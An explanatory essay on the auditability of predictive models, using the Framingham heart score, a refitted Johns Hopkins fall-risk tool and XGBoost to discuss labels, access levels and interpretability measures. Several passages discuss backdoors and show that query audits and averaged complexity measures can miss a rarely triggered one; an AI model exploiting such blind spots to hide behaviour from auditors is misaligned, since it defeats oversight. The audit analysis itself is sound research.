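# How auditable models are, from hand-written rules to learned networks

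## From hand-built to learned models, and what an audit is

A predictive model is a procedure that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction, such as the chance that a patient will have a heart attack or that the police will arrest a released prisoner again. People can write the procedure by hand or have a computer adjust it until its predictions fit past cases. Most models in use mix the two. Outsiders want to inspect these models because hospitals, courts and public agencies act on the results. How thoroughly they can inspect a model may depend on how much of it people wrote by hand.

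*Big Data and Machine Learning in Health Care* (Beam and Kohane, 2018), a commentary in the medical journal *JAMA*, proposed ordering models by that share. It presented machine learning as an extension of ordinary statistics. Its machine learning spectrum runs from models that people specify to models whose properties come from data, with rules of thumb at the bottom. *Demystifying Big Data and Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Black, 2018) quotes the commentary's view that there is "never a specific threshold wherein a model suddenly becomes machine learning".

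The Framingham risk score is low on the spectrum. It estimates a person's ten-year risk of heart disease from a few measurements such as age, cholesterol and blood pressure. Researchers chose those inputs and the form of the equation, then fitted the weights to records of more than 5,300 patients. Beam and Kohane say the rule "was in fact learned entirely from the data", but that is true only of the weights. Neural networks that detect diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease, in photographs of the eye are high on the spectrum. *Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in Public Health* describes one whose developers trained it on a very large set of labelled images without specifying lines, edges or other features for it to measure. It detected 87% of diseased cases and correctly identified 98% of healthy ones.

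A higher place on the spectrum does not mean a better model. Beam and Kohane warned that the most heavily learned algorithms carry "no guarantees of fairness, equitability, or even veracity", as Black reports. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Dermatology* (Gomolin, Netchiporouk and colleagues, 2020) discusses the spectrum and cites a systematic review by Christodoulou and colleagues, which found no objective advantage of machine learning over regression for yes-or-no clinical predictions. The same review gave reasons why learned models may do better on images and handwriting. Even at the top of the spectrum, people still set the hyperparameters (the settings that guide the learning) by hand, as *New horizons in prediction modelling using machine learning* points out.

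### One patient, eight kinds of model

Take a man of 60 who smokes. His total cholesterol is 220 mg/dL, his HDL ("good") cholesterol 45 and his untreated systolic blood pressure 140, and he has no diabetes. A later version of the Framingham score gives him a real number. *General cardiovascular risk profile for use in primary care* (2008) used data on 8,491 participants and a method called Cox regression, which models the time until an event. MSD Manuals' *Framingham 10-year risk of general cardiovascular disease in men (2008 paper)* sets out the equation. With the published values for smoking and untreated blood pressure filled in, and the diabetes term at zero, it reads:

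L = 3.06117 × ln(age) + 1.12370 × ln(total cholesterol) − 0.93263 × ln(HDL) + 1.93303 × ln(systolic pressure) + 0.65451 (for a smoker) − 23.9802

Risk = 1 − 0.88936^exp(L)

For this man, L = 12.533 + 6.061 − 3.550 + 9.552 + 0.655 − 23.980 = 1.271, which gives a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of about 34%. Without the smoking term, the risk would be 19.5%. Newer risk calculators have largely superseded the Framingham scores, according to MDCalc's *Framingham Risk Score for Hard Coronary Heart Disease*, but anyone with a pocket calculator can still check every step. Invented numbers can illustrate what other kinds of model would compute for him.

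A rule set is a list of if-then statements. For a patient who meets both conditions, the rule "If the patient is over 55 and smokes, refer him to a cardiologist" returns "refer", with no probability attached. A doctor might write such a rule from experience, but an algorithm can also find one, so the form of a rule set doesn't show whether it was hand-built or learned. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a three-rule list for predicting arrest, whose last rule predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list looks like a person's rule of thumb, but a program called CORELS found it by searching data.

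Point scores add up small whole numbers. Suppose age over 55 earns two points, smoking two, systolic pressure of 140 or more one, and cholesterol of 240 or more one. The man scores five, which a printed table lists as "high risk". A committee may have agreed on the points, or a statistician may have rounded them from a fitted equation.

Logistic regression drops the rounding. It multiplies each input by a fitted weight, adds the results to a starting value and converts the sum, the log-odds, into a probability between 0 and 1. With a starting value of −7 and weights of 0.06 per year of age, 0.7 for smoking and 0.015 per unit of systolic pressure, the man's sum is −7 + 3.6 + 0.7 + 2.1 = −0.6, which converts to 35%. Each weight can be interpreted separately. For example, the weight for smoking means that smoking roughly doubles the odds, whatever the patient's age or blood pressure.

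Because the weight per year of age is fixed, the fifth decade of life adds as much to the score as the seventh. An additive model removes this constraint by learning a curve for each input, called a shape function, and adding up the curves' values. The man might get +0.9 from the age curve at 60, +0.3 from the pressure curve at 140 and +0.5 for smoking, on top of a starting value of −2.2. The total of −0.5 converts to a probability of 38%. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) says such models keep much of the readability of linear ones, because no curve depends on a second input. However, some versions add a few curves for pairs of inputs.

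A decision tree sorts cases by a series of splits. The first might separate patients at age 55, and the next might separate smokers from the rest. These splits put the man in a group (a "leaf") where 33 of every 100 past patients fell ill, so his predicted risk is 33%. The training algorithm normally picks the splits and the cut-off ages, while people limit how deep the tree may grow.

A boosted-tree model may have 500 such trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The first tree adds 0.30 to the man's log-odds, the second adds 0.12, the third subtracts 0.05, and so on. Together with the starting value, they total −0.55, which is a probability of 37%. Anyone can read one of these trees, but 500 are too many to hold in mind together.

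Neural networks consist of layers of small units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the result, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. One unit might compute 0.04 × 60 + 1.2 − 0.01 × 140 − 1.5 = 0.7 for the man and pass 0.7 to the next layer, while another gets −0.4 and passes on zero. The last layer converts its inputs into a probability. A person could work through three units by hand in an afternoon, but an image network may have millions of weights, none of which has a label such as "smoking".

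A large language model is a neural network, usually with billions of weights. Developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, then train it further to follow instructions. A doctor could type in the man's details and ask for his heart risk, although nobody designed any part of the model to calculate it. To answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats. It might reply "about 30%" whether or not it has done the Framingham calculation correctly, and rewording the question might change the answer.

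### What an audit asks

An audit is an examination of a model against a stated question or standard, by someone who need not have built it. Published definitions differ in their details. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) requires the evaluation to be independent as well as systematic and evidence-based. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has a qualified party examine an organisation's records, technologies and claims to give assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), the auditor weighs evidence against a claim, a scope and criteria. For example, if a developer claims that an image classifier keeps a certain accuracy when images are noisy, the auditor can add that noise to test images and measure the accuracy.

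Four questions cover most of what auditors want to know about a model. One is whether it follows its specification. For the Framingham equation, an auditor recomputes the 34% and checks that the clinic uses the score only for the people it was meant for. Virtua's *Cardiovascular Disease (10-year risk)* describes them as people aged 30 to 74 who are free of cardiovascular disease at the start. Another question is whether the model treats groups alike, for instance whether its risk figures are as accurate for women as for men.

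An auditor may also ask whether the model relies on a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data for the wrong reason and fails elsewhere. Gomolin and colleagues describe a study by Winkler and colleagues in which surgical ink on the skin raised a melanoma detector's rate of false alarms. Finally, an auditor may ask whether the model has a hidden behaviour, such as a backdoor. A model with a backdoor makes ordinary predictions except on cases that contain some trigger.

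Auditors also need to know how well the model predicts, which is a separate question from those above. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take 100 patients who later had a heart attack and 100 who did not, and pair each patient in the first group with each in the second. AUROC is the share of those 10,000 pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who had the attack, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, halving every risk the model predicts would leave it unchanged but misinform every patient. Lipton (2016) also writes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a good AUROC offers little assurance against discrimination.

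Auditability is how reliably an auditor can answer such a question about a given model, and how much effort that takes. Verma and colleagues rightly distinguish it from transparency and explainability, since good records and logs can make a system checkable even when nobody can follow its arithmetic.

### Complexity, secrecy and missing standards

The phrase "black box" is used for several different obstacles to auditing a model. Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for transparent models, separates two of its meanings: a function too complicated for any human to comprehend, and a function that its owner keeps proprietary. The term "black-box model" is best kept for the complicated kind, such as a language model with billions of weights, which stays opaque even when its developer publishes every parameter. A model whose owner does not disclose it is a closed model, however simple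 it may be, and publishing it would remove that obstacle. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, is closed. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in its computation, but outsiders cannot say how complicated the formula is, because they have not seen it.

A third obstacle is the lack of a standard to judge against. Suppose an auditor finds that a heart-risk model overstates women's risk by three percentage points on average. Whether the model fails depends on a tolerance that somebody has to set, however readable the model's structure is. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits of how AI systems fit together with their surroundings, and fewer than 5% referred to an established standard or certification. The documents proposed more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 different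 qualities. Most were proposals rather than completed audits, and the searches date from late 2024, so practice may be somewhat better. Brundage and colleagues likewise treat a meaningful set of standards as essential to auditing.

Auditors describe how secret a model is by the access they get. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the usual terms. Query access, which the paper calls black-box, lets the auditor choose inputs and record outputs. Weight access, which it calls white-box, also lets the auditor inspect the parameters and intermediate computations, and retrain the model to see what else it can do. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results.

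How much weight access adds to query access depends on the model. With query access to the 2008 Framingham equation, an auditor can submit the man of 60 as a smoker and then as a non-smoker, and see the predicted risk fall from 34% to 19.5%. With weight access, the auditor can read the smoking weight, 0.65451, directly. If the auditor knows the form of the equation and the outputs are unrounded, eight well-chosen queries recover every weight needed to reproduce the men's score. Queries can't characterize a large network as completely. Casper and colleagues argue that it has far too many possible inputs to cover, so auditors rely on guesses about which ones matter and can miss backdoors.

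### The hypothesis

That contrast suggests that, in general, the more built-in structure a model has, the more auditable it is. Built-in structure means whatever people fixed before fitting the model, including the inputs and labels, the form of the equation, its constraints and thresholds, and sometimes the weights.

There are good reasons to expect the rule to hold. A model's structure can rule out some faults, so an auditor doesn't have to look for them. In an additive model without pair curves, for example, smoking adds the same amount to the log-odds at age 40 as at 70, so the auditor can skip faults in which one input changes the effect of another. Structure can also give the parts of a model a meaning. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) distinguishes shallow trees, which a person can work through as a whole, from linear and additive models, whose parts a person can study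 one at a time. Finally, a hand-built model tends to come with a document that states what it should do, whereas the developers of a retinopathy network never wrote down the rule they hoped it would learn.

There are serious doubts, though, and one concerns size. Lipton argues that deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and linear models with very many inputs can all be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) agrees that deep trees and linear models with hundreds of features stop being easy to interpret. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* suggests that a person of normal cognition can grasp a linear regression as a whole if it has at most two variables, or a tree if it has at most four leaves. The Framingham equation has too many variables to meet that standard.

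An auditor can also read a model's weight correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

Another objection is that auditors may not need to see inside a model at all. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and lists as an advantage that querying works the same way whatever the model's internal structure. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, goes further in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. She argues that an audit should decide whether something is going wrong, and that finding out where is a job for the engineers who will fix it. She tests models on records of how they treated real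 people.

That argument is persuasive for questions about group treatment. It is much weaker for hidden behaviour, because historical records can't show what a model does in response to a trigger that never occurred in them. The value of structure may therefore depend on the question as well as the model. The clearest evidence comes from planted flaws, which researchers put into a model so that they can score an audit against a known answer. If the hypothesis is right, auditors should find these flaws more often and with less effort when people fixed more of the model in advance. The hypothesis would be weakened if auditors failed to find the flaws in a hand-written rulebook, or if an auditor could fully understand a network from its weights.

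## Listing what people fixed and what the data fixed

To test the hypothesis on a real model, an auditor first has to list the model's parts and record whether people fixed each one or it came from data. The type of model is a poor guide to this, as rule lists show.

### The inventory

The inventory covers seven items: inputs, labels (the outcomes the model learns to predict), the form of the equation, constraints, weights, thresholds and training data. For each, the auditor records what it is, who or what fixed it, and which document shows this. "A hospital task force, 2003" is a useful record of who fixed an item, unlike "experts", because somebody can ask the task force's members about it. Often the source is mixed, as when an algorithm fitted a weight within limits that researchers set. The inventory should then include those limits too.

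Next, the auditor compares the documents with one another and with the model itself. If a document doesn't exist, the auditor records the gap as a finding. Such gaps are common. *Availability of Evidence for Predictive Machine Learning Algorithms in Primary Care*, a systematic review, found too little public evidence about these algorithms, especially those with FDA approval or a European CE mark.

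### Three versions of one fall-risk score

A Johns Hopkins study is a good test case because it compares a hand-built score, a refitted score and a heavily learned model on the same patients. The hand-built score is the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, which nurses in many hospitals use to estimate whether a patient will fall during their stay. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) refitted the tool's points to hospital records and trained XGBoost, a widely used program for building boosted trees, on the same records.

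The original points are unusually easy to trace. Poe and Dawson (2011), in *The Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool*, describe a task force of nurses, with a pharmacist and a physical therapist as occasional members, that replaced the hospital's old protocol in 2003. The task force looked at more than 100 publications, kept 65 for a graded review, and compared 15 existing tools before settling on seven areas of risk and a points scheme. Four of the developers and five other users then reviewed the wording in what they called a "murder board". A revision also raised the high-risk cutoff from above 10 points to above 13.

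| Part | Original points | Refitted points | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 18 yes-or-no items, chosen by the task force | The same 18; a longer version adds 22 from patient records | The same two sets |
| Labels | None; the task force worked from published evidence | High or low risk, judged by the precautions nurses took | Same as for the refit |
| Form | Sum of points | Sum of points | 100 trees; the data set the splits |
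| Constraints | Whole numbers | No negative weights; ordered grades within three categories | No limits on sign or order |
| Weights | Task force | Data, within the constraints | Data |
| Thresholds | 6 and 13, from the task force's protocol | 6 and 13, kept by the researchers | No risk categories |
| Training data | None | About 34,000 admissions to three hospitals | Same as for the refit |
| Main documents | The form and Poe and Dawson | Ganjkhanloo and colleagues | Ganjkhanloo and colleagues |

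The study's abstract gives AUROCs of 0.86 for the original points, 0.91 for the refit and 0.94 for XGBoost. These figures aren't directly comparable because, as the inputs row shows, the refit and XGBoost had 22 extra items. With the original 18 items alone, the refit reached 0.90 and XGBoost 0.93. The abstract also gives 20,208 high-risk and 13,941 low-risk admissions, but the study's own breakdown has these two numbers the other way round. The error is harmless here, but readers can catch this kind of error only by comparing documents.

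Even the inputs involve human judgement. A computer can read a patient's age from the record, but a nurse has to decide whether the patient is "impulsive". Raters seem to agree well, at least when using the Chinese version, for which *Discrepancies between fall risk and fall awareness in hospitalized elderly patients* cites an inter-rater reliability of 0.949.

The form itself, Johns Hopkins Health System's *Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool* (2007), also has rules that apply before the equation. A nurse who ticks "more than one fall within 6 months before admission", or a fall during the current stay, puts the patient straight into the high-risk category without adding up points. Complete paralysis or immobility puts the patient straight into the low-risk category. An auditor who inspected only the 18 weights would miss these rules.

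### How the refit works

The researchers call their method constrained score optimisation. It keeps the additive form of the original, so the score is still a sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₈x₁₈

Here each x is 1 if the item applies to the patient and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the item's weight. (For fitting, the researchers averaged each item over the patient's stay, so an x could also be a fraction.) The computer chooses the weights, much as in logistic regression. For a cut-off T, it converts the score into a probability that the patient has the high-risk label:

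p = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − T))

It then looks for the weights that make the recorded labels as likely as possible. The researchers fixed the starting value using the tool's existing cut-offs, T = 6 and T = 13, whereas ordinary logistic regression would fit it too. In the main analysis they gave the two cut-offs equal importance. They also weighted the admissions so that the high-risk and low-risk groups counted equally overall.

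For a patient who scores 9.9, the formula gives a probability of 98% with T = 6 and 4% with T = 13. If her label is "high risk", the 4% is a large error, and the computer can improve the fit by raising the weights of the items that apply to her. If her label is "low risk", the 98% is the large error, and lowering those weights improves the fit. Over thousands of patients, fitting tends to move high-risk scores above 13 and low-risk scores below 6, so nurses can keep using the categories they know.

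The search has two constraints. No weight may be negative, so no item can lower a patient's score. Within age, medication and equipment, a higher grade must count for at least as much as a lower one. For example, a patient aged 80 or over can't get fewer points for age than one aged 70 to 79.

A hand calculation for one patient shows what the refit changed. The patient is 75, has fallen once in the past six months, takes two high-risk drugs and needs help moving around.

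| Item | Original points | Refitted points |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 70 to 79 | 2 | 1.0 |
| One fall in the past six months | 5 | 0 |
| Two or more high-risk drugs | 5 | 2.4 |
| Needs assistance to move | 2 | 6.5 |
| Total | 14 | 9.9 |

She moves from high risk to moderate risk. Under the protocol that Poe and Dawson describe, high-risk patients qualify for more expensive precautions, such as an attendant who watches them, while moderate-risk patients get extras like a bed alarm as needed. An auditor can trace her change of category to particular items by hand in a minute.

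The refitted weights also show the effects of the constraints. Two or more high-risk drugs and a recent procedure under sedation are both worth 2.4 points, although the original form gave them 5 and 7. Fitting the data probably lowered the sedation weight until the ordering rule stopped it from falling further. The three cognition items also have equal weights, 4.0 each in the 18-item refit and 3.7 each in the 40-item version, but the study doesn't list an ordering rule for cognition. Three unconstrained weights are very unlikely to match in both versions by chance, so an auditor should ask for the code and look for a constraint that the paper leaves out. It's also worth asking why the 18 refitted weights add up to 49, exactly the original total, when no listed constraint requires it, though this may be a coincidence.

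### Why a recent fall earns no points

The strangest number in the refit is the zero for a recent fall, which contradicts both the task force and the wider evidence. In *A novel multistep approach to standardize the reported risk factors*, La Porta, Valpiani and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of falls in hospital and found that a tendency to fall roughly doubled the odds of another fall (odds ratio 2.2).

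The inventory suggests checking the label, because it wasn't based on whether patients fell. Falls are rare (498 of about 54,000 admissions had one), and precautions prevent some of them, so a patient who didn't fall may still have been in danger. The researchers therefore used precautions as a stand-in for risk. Clinicians picked out 12 of the 30 standard precautions as too costly for routine use, including bed alarms, constant observation and physical restraints. A patient counted as high-risk after receiving at least six of these per three-day window for a stretch of at least half the stay, and as low-risk after receiving no more than one. The researchers set aside the patients in between, except for 108 whose precautions matched those given to a high-risk patient just before a fall.

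A model fitted to this label learns which patients nurses protect. Several of the 12 precautions directly address an item on the form. An elimination schedule or a bladder device suits a patient with incontinence or urgency, frequent reorientation suits one with altered awareness, and a therapy consultation suits one who has trouble moving. None of the precautions is specific to a patient who fell last month but now walks well and thinks clearly. The refit raised the weights for elimination, altered awareness and assistance with moving, as this account would predict, and cut the weight for a recent fall.

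However, nurses choose precautions partly by the old score, which gave a recent fall five points, and that should have kept the new weight high. The average score and the daily number of targeted precautions had a correlation of 0.61, so nurses evidently departed from the score quite often, and a recent fall on its own doesn't seem to have influenced their choices much.

The label can't be the whole explanation, because the same team got a similar result with a different label. In *Joint Score-Threshold Optimization for Interpretable Risk Assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) labelled patients as high-risk only if they fell, and as low-risk if they neither fell nor received targeted precautions. A recent fall still earned only 1 point in the final version of that score. This comparison doesn't fully remove the influence of precautions, because they help define the low-risk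 group. Equipment such as drips and chest tubes earned nothing in the final falls-based score but up to 3.1 points in the precautions-based one, so its weight seems to depend more on the label than the weight for a recent fall does.

Overlap between items could also explain part of the drop. People who have fallen recently often need help to move, and once that need has added 6.5 points, the fall may add little. Lipton gives a similar example, in which the weight on flu vaccination changes sign depending on the other inputs. The override rules may also contribute. If nurses follow the form, patients with several recent falls never get a score, so the fall item covers only those with a single fall. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues don't say how they handled the overrides.

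A weight of zero doesn't necessarily mean "no effect" in this model either, because the method forbids negative weights and any item that the data would have given one ends up at zero. Without this constraint, a recent fall might have counted as a sign of *low* risk, an absurd result that would have revealed a problem with the label. The constraint made the score more sensible, but it also made that problem harder to notice. An auditor should ask the researchers to refit the model without the constraint, once with precautions as the label and once with falls.

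### What the label does to the accuracy figures

The label also changes what the AUROCs mean. The score of 0.86 measures how well the original points separate patients who received many precautions from those who received few. The same points do much worse against actual falls. *External validation of the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool* (2022) reports an AUROC of 0.67 across 17,263 admissions of Dutch patients aged 70 or over, and *Clinical study of falls among inpatients with hematological diseases* reports 0.73. Part of the gap arises because the Johns Hopkins study left out the ambiguous patients, who are the hardest to rank, and because age separates patients less well when all of them are 70 or over.

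Of the 498 admissions with a fall, 108 had the low-risk label. A model that matched the labels perfectly would have classified all 108 as low-risk.

The study also reports that, of the 498 patients who fell, the original points classified 183 as high-risk and the refit with the same 18 items classified 244. But the refit also flagged 12,429 admissions without a fall, up from 7,115. If a hospital kept the original points and treated a random 18% of its moderate-risk patients as high-risk, it would flag as many patients as the refit does and catch about 234 of the falls, only about 10 fewer than the refit catches at this cut-off.

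The paper estimates that the longer version of the refit could protect 35 more high-risk patients a week in a 500-bed hospital. This estimate is too high. Those patients were labeled high-risk because nurses were already giving them many of the costly precautions, so a higher score would often confirm a decision staff had already made.

### When the label definition moves

The minimum of six precautions was a choice, and the researchers tried every value from four to eight. The number of high-risk admissions fell from 20,527 with a minimum of four to 9,507 with a minimum of eight. They also measured how much each input's share of total importance varied across these definitions and across repeated splits of the data.

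In the refitted score, the least stable item was altered awareness, whose share ranged from 5.27% to 8.15%, a difference of 2.88 percentage points. In XGBoost, the share for needing assistance ranged from 11.00% to 35.15%, or 24.15 points. An auditor who asked which inputs XGBoost relies on would get quite different answers depending on a number someone chose when defining the label.

The refit probably is steadier, because its constraints limit how much its weights can change, but these figures exaggerate the contrast. For the refit, an item's importance is its weight divided by the sum of the weights, however few patients the item applies to. For XGBoost, importance is averaged over the patients using SHAP, a method that divides each prediction among the inputs. The SHAP share can therefore change when the mix of patients changes, even if the model stays the same. XGBoost also had a second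 measure of mobility, the AM-PAC score, whose share fell as the share for needing assistance rose, so the trees may just have used one mobility measure in place of the other. Computing SHAP values for both models would give a fairer comparison, and they are easy to compute for an additive score.

### Why "percentage learned" has no single answer

No single percentage describes how much of the refitted score was learned, because reasonable ways of counting give very different results. The score contains 20 numbers, 18 weights and two cut-offs, and the data determined the 18 weights, or 90% of the numbers. But the weights are only one of the seven parts in the inventory, or 14%. Accuracy gives a third measure. The task force's points raised the AUROC from 0.5, which is guessing, to 0.86, and fitting raised it to 0.90, so the data supplied a tenth of the improvement.

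People and data can also both help set a single weight. The data pushed the weight for a recent fall down to zero, and it stopped there because the researchers had ruled out negative weights. Knowing this is more useful in an audit than a percentage split between people and data, because it identifies a decision that someone can question.

People choose the label even in the most heavily learned models. XGBoost learned its own splits and weights, but it was trained on the same precautions as the refit, with the same minimum of six. For a network that detects retinopathy, somebody has to decide which photographs count as diseased. In a language model's first stage of training, the labels come from the text itself, but the developers choose the text and the task.

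A more flexible model doesn't correct a bad label, and may reproduce its faults more exactly. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues found that race and sex contributed little to any of their models, and suggest that the risk of falling doesn't depend on them. But their label shows only that race and sex added little to the prediction of who received precautions. If nurses had taken fewer precautions for one group than its real risk warranted, more of its members would have been labeled low-risk, and XGBoost could have scored 0.94 by reproducing those labels.

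## Measuring how far a model can be understood

An inventory shows who fixed each part of a model, but not whether anyone can understand the whole model. The refitted fall score and XGBoost used the same label and inputs, yet a nurse can check only the score by hand. Researchers have tried to measure that difference by defining what understanding a model would involve, counting its parts or interactions, proving how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about it, or testing people.

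### Definitions of understanding

Lipton separates three properties. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. It is algorithmically transparent if people understand how its training behaves. People can prove that training a linear model reaches a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

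A model can have one of these properties without the others. A linear model with inputs labelled "factor 1" to "factor 12" is easy to simulate, but nobody can say what its weights mean. Simulatability is also ambiguous, as Lipton points out, because a model can be large even if each prediction takes only a few steps. A balanced decision tree with 1,000 leaves needs only about ten yes-or-no questions per patient, but an auditor must read all 1,000 leaves to know what it does for every patient.

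The refitted fall score does well on all three. A nurse can add it up, each weight belongs to a named item, and the computer can't get stuck on an inferior solution when fitting the weights. A second team with the same records and constraints should therefore get nearly the same points, which an auditor can compare with the published ones.

These definitions help clarify what someone means by "interpretable", but they don't measure how interpretable a model is. Sankaran (2024), in *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI*, observes that we can call a model simulatable without knowing how much effort a prediction takes or whether the prediction is accurate.

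Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, treats understanding as a matter of degree and argues that linear models and small trees are easy to understand for different reasons. In a linear model, a given change in an input changes the output by the same amount everywhere, so what an auditor learns from one patient holds for all of them. An auditor can't infer a tree's behaviour in one region from its behaviour in another. People understand a tree from the top down, by following how the splits divide the patients into groups and then reading the value for each group. Additive models are closer to linear ones, although the auditor has to look at a whole curve for each input.

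Räz looked for a mathematical property that all highly interpretable models share and found none, since small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone. Multivariate adaptive regression splines combine features of linear models and trees, and the method's formula for choosing a final model penalises extra variables as well as extra splits. There is no theory for how to balance the two penalties. Any single scale that ranks linear models against trees has the same problem, because somebody must decide how many weights count against a model as much as one split.

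Räz also sets aside whether a model matches the world. On this view, the flu-vaccination weight that changes sign depending on the other inputs is a problem for people who want to learn about flu, but the model itself is still perfectly understandable. That distinction is fair in philosophy, but an auditor needs to understand both the model and how it relates to the world. Anyone could see that the refitted score assigned zero to a recent fall, but interpreting that zero required an investigation of the label.

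### Counting parts and interactions

The simplest structural measures are counts of non-zero weights, leaves or parameters. They are easy to compute, reproducible, and work well for comparing models of the same type. For example, a tree with four leaves is easier to read than one with forty. They are much less informative across types, because 18 weights are not equivalent to 18 leaves, and two models of very different sizes can compute the same function.

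*Quantifying Model Complexity via Functional Decomposition for Better Post-Hoc Interpretability* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2019) measures the complexity of the function a model computes. Any prediction function can be split into a constant, a main effect for each input, and a remainder that contains the interactions, where the effect of one input depends on another. The paper derives three measures from this split: the number of inputs the model uses, the number of coefficients needed to approximate each main effect with straight lines, and interaction strength, which is the share of the variation in predictions that the main effects do not reproduce.

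For example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The main effects are x₁ and x₂, and the interaction is x₁x₂.

| x₁ | x₂ | f | Sum of main effects | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The average of f is zero, so its variance is the average of the squares, (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3. The remainder has a variance of 1, so the interaction strength is 1/3. The software package hstats computes a similar statistic for any model.

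Suppose x₁ = +1 means that a patient smokes and x₂ = +1 that the patient is over 55. An auditor who saw only the main effects would conclude that smoking adds 2 to the score at any age, when it actually adds 4 for patients over 55 and nothing for younger ones. A high interaction strength means that main effects alone can mislead an auditor in this way.

However, the same function is very easy to read as a rule that gives a score of 3 to smokers over 55 and −1 to everyone else. A tree with three leaves can express it. Molnar and colleagues acknowledge that short trees can get high scores for interaction strength and for the complexity of their main effects. Interaction strength measures how much a set of one-input curves leaves out, not how hard the model is to read in its own form.

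The measure is most useful for large models. Molnar and colleagues trained random forests, which average the predictions of many trees, on several data sets. The forest's interaction strength was 0.06 for bike rentals and 0.30 for a data set on abalone. Nine curves, one for each input, reproduce about 94% of the variation in the bike forest's predictions, though a count of trees would make both forests look equally opaque. An auditor can calculate all this with only query access to the model. To find out whether a model uses an input, for example, the auditor swaps in values from other cases and checks whether any prediction changes. In one test on decision trees, this method's count of the inputs used was off by 0.28 on average with ten sampled cases and was always correct with 500.

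Because these measures are averages over ordinary data, a rare fault barely affects them. Suppose an additive model's predictions have a variance of 1, and somebody adds a backdoor that raises the score by 3 when a certain combination of inputs occurs, which happens in one case out of 10,000. The backdoor contributes a variance of about 9 × 0.0001 = 0.0009, so the interaction strength stays below 0.001. Rounded to two decimals, it is 0.00, the same as for the model without the backdoor.

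### Capacity

Capacity is how wide a range of input-output patterns a class of models can fit. Rademacher complexity measures it by checking how well the class can fit pure noise. Take n cases and flip a coin to give each one a label σ of +1 or −1. Then find the model f in the class that agrees best with these labels, and repeat with new coin flips. The average level of agreement is the complexity:

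R = average over coin flips of [ largest value of (1/n) × (σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)) ]

If every model in the class answers +1 or −1, R lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the data contain two patients of different ages, and the class has only one rule, which calls both high-risk. That rule gets both patients right for one of the four possible pairs of labels, both wrong for another, and one right for the other two, so R = 0. If the class also includes the rule "nobody is high-risk", training can fit two pairs perfectly and get one patient right in the other two, so R = 0.5. If it also includes rules that split the patients by age in either direction, training can fit all four pairs, so R = 1. Räz notes that a tree of unlimited size can fit any finite data set in which no two cases have the same inputs but different labels.

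Capacity is a fairly direct measure of built-in structure, because each choice people fix in advance removes some functions that training could have produced. But it is a poor measure of how readable the finished model is. A 5,000-page hand-written rulebook has zero capacity because it is a single fixed function, while a flexible training method may produce a tree with only two leaves. Theorists have also linked capacity to how hard a model is to audit through queries.

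### How SHAP and LIME work

When a model is too large to read, auditors often turn to a post hoc explanation. SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a payout among players, the Shapley value. It starts from the average prediction, reveals the patient's inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected prediction. Because the order matters, it averages over all orders. With v(S) as the expected prediction when only the inputs in the set S are known, input i receives

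φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The prediction for the smoker over 55 in the example above starts at the average, 0. Revealing that he smokes raises it to 1, and then revealing his age raises it to 3. In that order smoking gets 1 and age gets 2, while in the reverse order smoking gets 2 and age gets 1. SHAP averages the two orders and assigns 1.5 to each feature, and these values add up to his score of 3.

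An exact calculation needs v(S) for every set of inputs. The number of sets doubles with each additional input, as *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) points out. The 18 items of the fall score have 262,144 sets, and the 40-item version has about 1.1 trillion. The usual remedy is to sample orders at random, which gives an estimate with variance inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled. Some models allow an exact shortcut. In an additive score with independent inputs, an item's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average. If 40% of patients needed help to move, the refitted weight of 6.5 would give a patient who needs help 6.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 3.9 points.

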